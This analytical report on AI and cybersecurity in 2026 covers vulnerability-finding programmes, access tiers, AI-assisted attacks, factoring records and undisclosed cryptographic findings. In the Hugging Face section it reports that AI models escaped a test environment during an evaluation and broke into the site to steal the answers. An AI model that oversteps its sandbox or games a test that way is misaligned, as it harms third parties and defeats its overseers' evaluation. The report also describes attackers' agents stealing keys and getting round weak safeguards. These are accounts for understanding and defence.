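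The stronger model was only part of the reason for the jump. Mozilla had first built its harness around Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, and had already found many unknown flaws with it. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, engineers had spent weeks adjusting the prompts, removing duplicate reports and running searches in parallel. Anthropic notes that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148, but the search had also grown between the two releases.

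Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three identifiers, which shows another weakness in counting CVEs. Mozilla is not one of Mosk's 13 firms, but any firm that groups bugs this way would seem to have found far fewer than it did, and one that stopped doing so in 2026 would seem to have improved even if it found no more bugs than before.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

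More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Few open-source projects have that many to spare.

Mosk found no sign that fixing had slowed. One of his tests used vulnerabilities that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys them from researchers, had reported to software companies. Glasswing firms fixed these as quickly as before, and his data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

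But these tests include only flaws that somebody eventually fixed or disclosed. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, so his tests could have missed a large backlog.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software show such a backlog. Of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to projects by 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had already addressed the first point, saying that most of the reports were still within the 90 days that developers normally get before details become public. It withheld details because publishing an unfixed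 flaw would help attackers.

That explanation is weaker now. By 2 November, according to its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 without an independent check, so some of those without a known fix may be false alarms. But outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, and only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers.

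Both sets of results could be right, because Mosk's tests mainly cover companies and distributions with security staff, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using a public Claude model to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to organisations that fix open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

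### What happened to attacks

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, since many people are slow to install the fix. Mosk therefore checked how many of the newly disclosed flaws attackers had exploited.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share does not show a fall in attacks. If attackers exploit 7 flaws out of 500, and later 7 out of 1,500, the share falls by two-thirds even though they exploit just as many flaws.

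The result is still mildly good news, because there is no evidence that attackers used the extra flaws more, even though these looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system and the number with publicly available exploit code grew roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk calls the falling share suggestive, because with only 13 firms the estimate may be less precise than it looks. Exploited flaws are also rare, so his counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Before Glasswing began, attackers may already have prepared exploits for many of the flaws they used in the summer.

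Mosk measured what firms gained from having the model, not what they gained from others not having it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the 13 firms could have made the same discoveries, and so could thousands of others. The case for restricting it depends on how much damage attackers would have done in the meantime, which nobody has measured. The case looks strongest for the launch partners' most widely used products, where a fix protects many people. It is weaker for a flaw that has been reported to a maintainer but remains unfixed when a model like GLM-5.3 becomes able to find it too.

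### Researchers and countries left out

Independent researchers had to compete with companies that now had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products later reported 57% fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products. They were no more likely to stop work altogether.

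This probably helped the companies whose products received more attention. The researchers may have lost money, but Mosk had no data on their earnings. Even researchers who had concentrated on Glasswing products reported only about one fewer flaw in them every two years, and part of the decline may have started before the launch.

AI has caused these researchers other problems. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, reported that several bug bounty programmes had shut down, or banned AI-written reports, after receiving too many poor ones. A researcher with access to a better model and the means to check its findings might have had more success.

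Excluding Chinese firms also affects people outside China. Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link, three of the Chinese firms with the most recorded flaws, make routers, and criminals often take over insecure routers and cameras to use in other attacks. Keeping the model from Chinese firms may stop some of them passing what they learn to their government, but it leaves their customers with more unfixed flaws. Chinese firms could use Chinese models instead, though until GLM-5.3 these were much worse at writing exploits.

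### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The attack turned out to have come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it happened during a model evaluation. Willison explains that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards for a hacking test, and that the models escaped their test environment to steal the answers.

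Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine. They sent the logs to commercial frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would normally take days.

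A software executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* said that Hugging Face had used open models because it could not access sufficiently capable frontier ones. Hugging Face itself said that it could access frontier models, but that their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access harms security. It is a good argument against filters that block investigations, but a weaker one against restricting Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, and that work does not require the best exploit-writing model. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep stolen passwords and other sensitive data there, which is a reason to use an open-weight model even when the filters are off. However, GLM-5.2 needs nearly 380 GB of memory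 even at 4 bits per parameter, and a small company under attack may not have a suitable server.

### Daybreak and access by type of work

Developers have since moved towards granting access based on the work someone does. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that decisions about access were already giving the two companies power over who could compete in the security business.

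In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Anthropic followed in October with three levels, all of which include its Mythos models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest level.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, finding and fixing flaws | Individuals and organisations |
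| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Developing exploits, advanced security testing | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Developing exploits, authorised break-ins | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

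Independent researchers who have a paid plan and prove their identity can now use Mythos models at the Defense level, about six months after the launch partners were announced. They still cannot get Anthropic's permission to develop exploits, whereas OpenAI will consider individuals for Daybreak Red.

The two Daybreak levels differ more in which requests the models complete than in how capable the models are. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as combining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of these requests with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available under Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Yet the general model did better than the specialised one on ExploitBench's standard setting.

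Daybreak Blue removes the kind of filter that stopped Hugging Face, but only for people who have already been approved. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, but the intruders at Hugging Face spread through several of its internal systems in a weekend.

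## Who has used these abilities: the attacks of autumn 2026 and two factoring records

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests and from companies searching their own software. In November 2026, British and American agencies reported that criminals and governments were using AI in a growing number of real attacks. Both countries' agencies said the attackers were using familiar techniques faster and on more targets. They did not report any of the difficult exploits that had made Anthropic worry about Mythos Preview.

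### The British and American warnings

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used harnesses that security testers had written for breaking into systems with the owner's permission. They connected these to cheap open-weight models, or bought access to models from illegal resellers.

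According to the NCSC, such tools work faster than a human attacker, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Infosecurity Magazine gives default passwords and badly configured systems as examples. The attacks create a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Victims suffered effects ranging from outages to compromised systems (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

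The FBI had issued an alert about one of these tools on 13 November. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the alert, which dates the misuse to August at the latest. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available, so the withdrawal did little good, as would be the case with a model's released weights.

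On 5 December, the FBI issued a second warning about AI-assisted campaigns, which had targeted critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

Figures for these attacks often count all targets, though far fewer were breached. After one attack on a software supplier, the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that they got into all of them, but the FBI mentioned only attempts. iAfrica reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised systems, or about 7% of those targeted. A Chinese espionage group used the same tool against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and broke into at least nine.

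### How investigators know that AI was involved

Some of the best evidence comes from Amazon, which runs decoy systems to attract intruders, including some that look like services for reaching language models. The attackers' AI agents sent requests to these decoys, and the requests contained records of what the agents had been doing, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

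The records covered a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November. The agents stole access keys for AI models, checked that they worked, and used them to run the search for more keys. The records listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon warns that the agents did not necessarily breach them all. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the people behind the campaign were linked to China.

South Korean police detained seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with the tool described in the FBI's alert.

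In other cases, investigators infer the use of AI from an intruder's behaviour. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, describes an attempt on another Amazon decoy that lasted 12.7 minutes and contained no typing mistakes. This may point to AI, but an ordinary program written in advance doesn't make typing mistakes either.

The evidence is even weaker for the most alarming American cases. The New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China of using the same tool to breach an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. American agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese link, and China denies it. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that an FBI official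 saw no apparent connection between the tool and the mid-November problems at the National Security Agency, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft Outlook.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the best numbers on how fast breaches increased, but we can learn little about AI from them. Companies there must report a leak of personal information within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, or under seven a day, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day.

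Some of the 830 reports probably describe the same attacks, because a break-in at one supplier can expose the data of many clients. An October breach at a company that provides disaster information may have leaked staff records from 22 police forces, according to The Straits Times' *Data breach threatens to expose 125,000 staff records across Japan’s police forces*.

A separate count by the MM Research Institute is much lower but also rose steeply. The institute recorded 193 incidents in October, 2.4 times as many as in September and more than four times as many as in June, according to TRT Haber's summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

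The increase is therefore too large to be explained by double counting. Neither count records whether the attackers used AI. Experts think many did, and the timing fits the spread of the new tools. But companies may also have found more intrusions because the first big breaches prompted them to check.

British figures can't yet confirm the pattern, because the NCSC's last reporting year ended on 31 August, just before the rise began. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

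### Earlier attacks with closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, including finding targets, exploiting vulnerabilities and collecting passwords, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions, according to *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a software executive.

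The agents were not very reliable. ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, noted at the time Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude had made up usernames and passwords and had claimed to find secrets that were public. The spies would have had to check every result, so the agents saved them less work than the 80 to 90% figure implies.

In early 2026 Amazon described a less skilled intruder who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The intruder relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on from better-defended targets. The attacks of autumn 2026 were similar in these ways, but more people carried them out.

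Attackers kept using closed models after cheaper ones became available. A Chinese-speaking attacker used the tool from the FBI's alert with Claude coding agents to attack three South Korean banks, exposing data on about 67,000 people. Russian hackers used Claude models to send deceptive emails and get into Ukrainian officials' accounts, according to Glavcom's *Росія та Китай посилять кібератаки за допомогою ШІ до 2028 року*.

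### Did attackers need open weights?

Most of the attackers probably did not run everything on their own machines. The tool in the FBI's alert contains no model and works with Claude and GPT as well as open-weight models. Some attackers also bought access from resellers or stole it, which they would not have needed to do if they had run everything themselves.

The attackers did prefer open-weight models. Greig (2026), writing for The Record, quotes the FBI's finding that Chinese models were the most common on copies of the tool that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models were much more common than the rest. The FBI attributes this to the models being cheap and capable enough, and doing little to prevent misuse.

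An attacker gets all three of these advantages by renting DeepSeek's models, without downloading anything. Open weights still matter indirectly, because they let many companies offer the same model, which keeps the price down and makes it hard for any one company to shut an attacker out. Anthropic was able to disrupt the 2025 espionage campaign because it ran the model the spies were using, and it could not have done so if they had been running DeepSeek on their own server.

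Some uses depend on having the weights. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's annual report found that Russian cyber actors were adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, so they did not have to develop their own. This is the agency's own observation, which the public cannot check, but it matches a 2025 NCSC forecast that most groups would use or repurpose commercial and open models, and that only the most capable states would get the full benefit of AI.

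The record is also biased towards closed models, especially for the early cases. Anthropic can read what its customers ask Claude to do, and it publishes reports when it finds abuse. Nobody has equivalent logs for a model running on an attacker's own hardware, so similar attacks with open-weight models in 2025 could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How much AI helps beginners

The FBI said in its November alert that the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, an FBI official, made a similar claim in June 2024, when she said that AI could take a beginner to an intermediate level (FedScoop, *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’*, 2024). She based this on her impression of the attackers she had seen, some of whom she said were becoming "at least mildly better" because of AI.

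Meta tested the idea in the same year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 62 volunteers from its staff, half of them experienced in attacking systems and half novices, attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with Llama 3.1 405B as well. The model made no significant difference to either group.

That result is a poor guide to 2026. Llama 3.1 was much weaker than today's models, and the volunteers had to ask it questions and carry out the steps themselves, whereas current tools carry out most of the steps. Everyone also used the model on their second challenge, so practice could have affected the results.

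Evidence from real crimes suggests the opposite, but it has no control group. TechRadar's article recounts a case from 2025 in which criminals with little technical skill used Claude to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), then sold it for $400 to $1,200. In a more recent attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder picked the target and gave the model rudimentary instructions to find a way in. The agent exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike, who described the attack at a conference in November, said that many groups needed only older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

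The Argentine attack did not require much skill, but the intruder may have had plenty. The NCSC thinks the tools don't let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach. If that is right, the tools most help people below the typical level and skilled groups that had been short of time. Researchers could measure how much beginners gain by giving a current agent to a random half of a group of novices and having everyone try to break into the same practice network.

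Counting installed tools does not answer the question either, because legitimate testers also use them and one attacker may run several. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 publicly visible control panels for the tool in the FBI's alert, and another firm, Infrawatch, found tools of this general kind on 8,105 machines.

### From a demonstration to common misuse

The dates allow a rough estimate of how long abilities take to reach ordinary attackers:

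| Ability | First public evidence | Common in attacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent doing most of a break-in | November 2025 | From September 2026 | About 10 months |
| The free tool in the FBI's alert | July or August 2026 | By October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Building difficult exploits, as Mythos Preview did | April 2026 | Not reported by late November | More than 7 months so far |

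The first delay is closer to a year if measured from the espionage campaign itself, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. Either way, it is longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models usually trail closed ones in hacking tests. So good enough models were probably available for some time before the wave of attacks, as Loui's remark about older models also suggests. The change came in the summer of 2026, when someone published a harness that worked with almost any model and took little skill to operate.

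This is only one example, and what counts as "common" is a matter of judgement. A well-funded spy agency and a criminal gang also want different things from AI, so the gang might never copy some of what the agency does.

The third row needs the most caution. GLM-5.3 brought this level of exploit writing to a downloadable model in August, only about three months before the NCSC reported no new weaknesses. Attackers may not have needed it while so many systems still had default passwords. A group that built a valuable exploit would also try to use it quietly, and the victim might not know what to report.

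### Two factoring records in 16 days

In September 2026 AI agents helped to set two records in a quite different kind of codebreaking, this time by people who announced what they were doing. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to make a larger number. The public part of an RSA key contains a number n:

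n = p × q

where p and q are secret primes. If n is 3,233, a little trial and error gives 53 × 61. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and anyone who found p and q could read messages meant for the key's owner. To measure progress, researchers factor a set of published challenge numbers, which protect nobody's data.

The factoring record had stood at 829 bits (250 digits) since 2020. On 3 September Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits using Devin, the company's coding agent. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits using Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and the calculations then ran on otherwise idle machines.

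The standard estimate of the work involved, for the best publicly known method of factoring numbers this large, is

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out some details, so it is better for comparing sizes than for predicting costs:

| Size of n | Decimal digits | Work compared with the 2020 record |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 250 | 1 |
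| 862 bits | 260 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 270 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | 309 | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | 617 | 230 billion |

Each of the September records therefore took about two and a half times as much work as the one before. Adapting factoring software to new hardware used to be a job for specialists, but agents that anyone can pay for now do much of it. Lu and Weis also had large numbers of GPUs, which a subscription to Devin or Claude does not include. Someone with the same agent and one gaming card could get the software but would not have enough computing power to set a record with it.

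The autumn break-ins needed far less computing than factoring, and an attacker could rent it cheaply or steal it. The ability to factor large keys spreads more like the ability to train a model, reaching organisations with a lot of hardware first. Weis said that many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, which by the formula takes about 30 times as much work as his record.

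Defenders can respond by using longer keys. Moving from 1,024 bits to the now common 2,048 makes factoring about a billion times harder by the same formula, and no plausible growth in rented GPUs would make up for that. A better mathematical method might make up for it, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

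## What the public sees: free chatbots and unreleased models

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who runs the *nanochat* project, argued that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different products. Many had tried free ChatGPT the year before, laughed at its mistakes and still judged AI by that experience. Meanwhile, programmers who paid for the best coding agents watched them finish work that used to take days.

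The simplest version of this argument has three premises. There is strong evidence that most people use free versions, mixed evidence that those versions are much weaker, and little evidence that people judge AI by what they use.

### How many people pay

By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paid subscriptions, including business ones, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). Paid subscriptions equalled about 8% of weekly users, up from about 6.5% in February, when ChatGPT had 900 million users, 50 million subscribers and 9 million business accounts.

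Even some paying users don't get a better model. The Go plan costs about $5 a month in India, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, and comes with the same model as a free account. If the December total includes Go, fewer than 8% of users have the stronger model.

Subscribers may also leave the best model unused. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day had recently risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7%. Free accounts have had a "Think" button for harder questions since August 2026, so for some questions, pressing the button may now matter as much as having a subscription.

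These figures cover only ChatGPT, and some free users have a stronger model at work. But the first premise would hold even if several times as many people had access to stronger models as the subscription figures suggest.

### How much weaker the free versions are

The worst example is ChatGPT's voice mode. Willison (2026) noted in April that it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and concluded that it ran on a GPT-4o-era model. It was about two years out of date, though people might expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one.

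The gap in text chat is harder to measure. In August 2026 free accounts moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, and most subscribers used GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was the family's frontier model. Luna belongs to the class OpenAI used to call "nano", according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models*. Sol cost developers 25 times as much as Luna, which cost $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

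Yet Luna and Sol were close on OpenAI's own test of medical, legal and financial questions. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Removes Text Chat Limit For Free Users* (2026) reports that Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol 68% fewer. For every 100 errors GPT-5.5 Instant made, Luna would make 38 and Sol 32. Luna replaced GPT-5.5 on free accounts, so free users who hadn't tried ChatGPT since July missed a much larger improvement than a subscription would have added in August.

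OpenAI chose that test, and it doesn't measure long tasks, where a small difference in reliability matters more. On Artificial Analysis's older index, Luna scored about the same as Qwen3.8 27B, which runs on a gaming graphics card, while Sol ranked above Kimi K3. The coding agents that impressed Karpathy also depend on their harness, and someone comparing two chat windows would see little of what the harness adds.

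So the second premise holds for voice mode and probably for long technical work, but it is weak for the questions most people would think to ask.

### Do people judge AI by what they use?

Karpathy's opinion of AI agents went out of date within about two months, even though he had been using the best available tools. In October 2025 he called agents far from reliable, as Fortune (2025) reported. Over the December break he tried the latest models and found that he could no longer remember when he had last corrected one. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that people who knew AI from the previous year's ChatGPT "had to look again".

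Karpathy also attributes the disagreement to uneven progress. Models have improved most in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers during training and where business customers pay well. A subscriber who wants help with a letter may notice little change. If Karpathy is right, much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the best model, because most people have no large programming job to try it on.

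Surveys find a wide gap between what experts and the public expect from AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Similarly, 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

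Free chatbots can't explain most of that. Pew surveyed the public in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. Free ChatGPT users already had limited access to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, but only a third of the adults surveyed had ever used a chatbot. The rest must have formed their opinions in some other way, perhaps from the news, their employers or their views of technology companies.

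Their worries also suggest that model quality doesn't explain why experts and the public see AI differently. Nearly all the experts used chatbots, yet they were about as likely as the public to be very concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information (70% and 66%). The two groups differed far more over job losses, which greatly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts. The experts worked in the field, so they had less to fear from AI and more reason to think well of it.

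People can also dislike AI without underestimating it. An accountant who thinks AI can do accounts has more reason to worry than one who thinks it can't. Pew mostly asked what people expected AI to do to society, so we can infer little from the answers about how capable they thought it was.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give a random half of a group access to the best agent for several months, along with work that suits it, then ask everyone what AI can do and whether they welcome it. If weak models are the problem, the people given the agent should answer the first question very differently from the rest, though they might welcome AI either more or less.

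### The cryptography findings of December 2026

People who subscribe to the best public model still can't see what the laboratories have. In the clearest recent example, Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find cryptographic weaknesses, which they disclosed on 5 December 2026.

According to the joint statement published by OpenAI, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a bug in one program would not remove them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST approved to withstand quantum computers, because those use different mathematics. The two companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to these methods, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

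The companies did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries, or the names of the affected algorithms and the models. They also did not say how much computing an attack would need, which determines who could carry one out. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He adds that Google had made similar but lesser progress, and that the companies had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer.

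Anthropic had handled an earlier set of results differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them with little risk.

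The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) how outsiders can check such work. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but human experts still have to check that the right theorem was proved.

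Nobody outside the companies can do this for the December findings, but there are decent reasons to believe them. The two rival companies found weaknesses separately, US agencies assessed the discoveries with them, and both are paying to replace their own systems early. But their interests are mixed. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to impress investors while reassuring governments.

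A company could sometimes prove it had such an ability without publishing the method. If it had a much faster way to factor, for example, it could factor a challenge number well beyond the September records, and anyone could check the answer by multiplication. But that would reveal which system was in danger, and it wouldn't work if the attack still took too much computation to run.

### How officials and investors reacted

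Three US agencies, including the NSA, had already announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but expected criminals and hostile states to get such abilities eventually. They wanted companies to upgrade before then.

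Britain's response was calmer. The NCSC (2026) recommended a "measured approach" for most users and repeated its existing advice to finish the most urgent changes by the start of 2031, three and a half years later than the date Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves. Both timetables may be sensible, since the companies know more about the attacks and have unusually valuable secrets to protect, but an ordinary business can't tell which one suits it.

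It is unclear whether the research continues. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause it and that some may not have done so. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement as apparent confirmation that testing was going on, because in it the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing research would not stop adversaries. The companies said they test their models' cryptographic abilities, but didn't mention the request to pause.

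Officials had not named elliptic curve cryptography, which Bitcoin depends on, so investors had to guess whether Bitcoin was affected. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, warned that systems using this cryptography could be at risk, according to Mint's *AI breakthrough rattles Bitcoin* (2026). Bitcoin's price fell from above $59,000 on Wednesday 2 December to $48,260 on Friday, according to ETV Bharat's *Why A Cybersecurity Scare Sent Bitcoin And Other Cryptocurrencies Down Sharply?* (2026). On Saturday it reached $40,906, about 31% below Wednesday's level, then recovered to around $44,500 after the joint statement, according to ynet's *נחתך בחצי תוך חודש* (2026).

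The scare was one of several causes. Bitcoin had already lost about 22% in November, when investors withdrew $6.2 billion from American bitcoin funds. High bond yields were also making it less attractive. Forced sales made the fall steeper, as about $1.4 billion of bets made with borrowed money collapsed within 24 hours.

Some people also misunderstood the danger. Before the joint statement, ETV Bharat described the NSA's warning as being about quantum computers, and analysts at Citigroup wrote about "quantum risk". The companies had used AI to find mathematical weaknesses, so a lack of powerful quantum computers would be no reason to wait.

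### The months before a release

The lags of four to seven months in earlier comparisons leave out the time a developer uses a finished model privately. For anyone who wants to know how long an ability has existed before strangers can download it, the sum is

total wait = private period + lag after release

The total wait for GPT-4 was about 23 months, including seven before its release. SemiAnalysis researchers assume that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026. If so, GLM-5.3 reached similar results in exploit writing six months later, though the public could have counted only four of those months.

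At the frontier's recent pace, a model kept private for four months could be well ahead of anything the public has seen. The gap could be about as large as the one between Kimi K3 and the best released closed model when Kimi K3 came out.

Laboratories spend some of the time before a release on safety tests, but some delays have other causes. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Anthropic had said the reason was security. Both reasons could be true, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each mattered.

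Governments can also lengthen the public's wait for new models. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give officials a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

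A release date can be misleading, because the public may get only some of a model's abilities. When OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release Astra broadly, it planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Anyone who tested only the public version would have underestimated the model.

Chinese developers also keep models private before releasing them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that they might well have very good unreleased models. Most known long delays before release are American, so American laboratories are probably further ahead of Chinese ones than release dates suggest, but nobody can confirm this from public records.

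### When people overestimate the followers

People who hear about a cheap or downloadable rival model can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the leading labs have lost their advantage. This mistake was most expensive after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had tried the model and read analyses of it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost 17% of its value. Developers paid $2.19 per million tokens of R1 output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek's reported training costs were also very low. Investors inferred that the industry would need fewer chips.

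It needed more. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026. Taboga also looked at OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from four US companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
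| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The American companies lost much of their share on OpenRouter, but developers used their closed models nearly forty times as much as before. People used more AI because it had become cheaper, and reasoning models and agents needed more tokens per job. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so these shares would be a poor guide to what ordinary users do.

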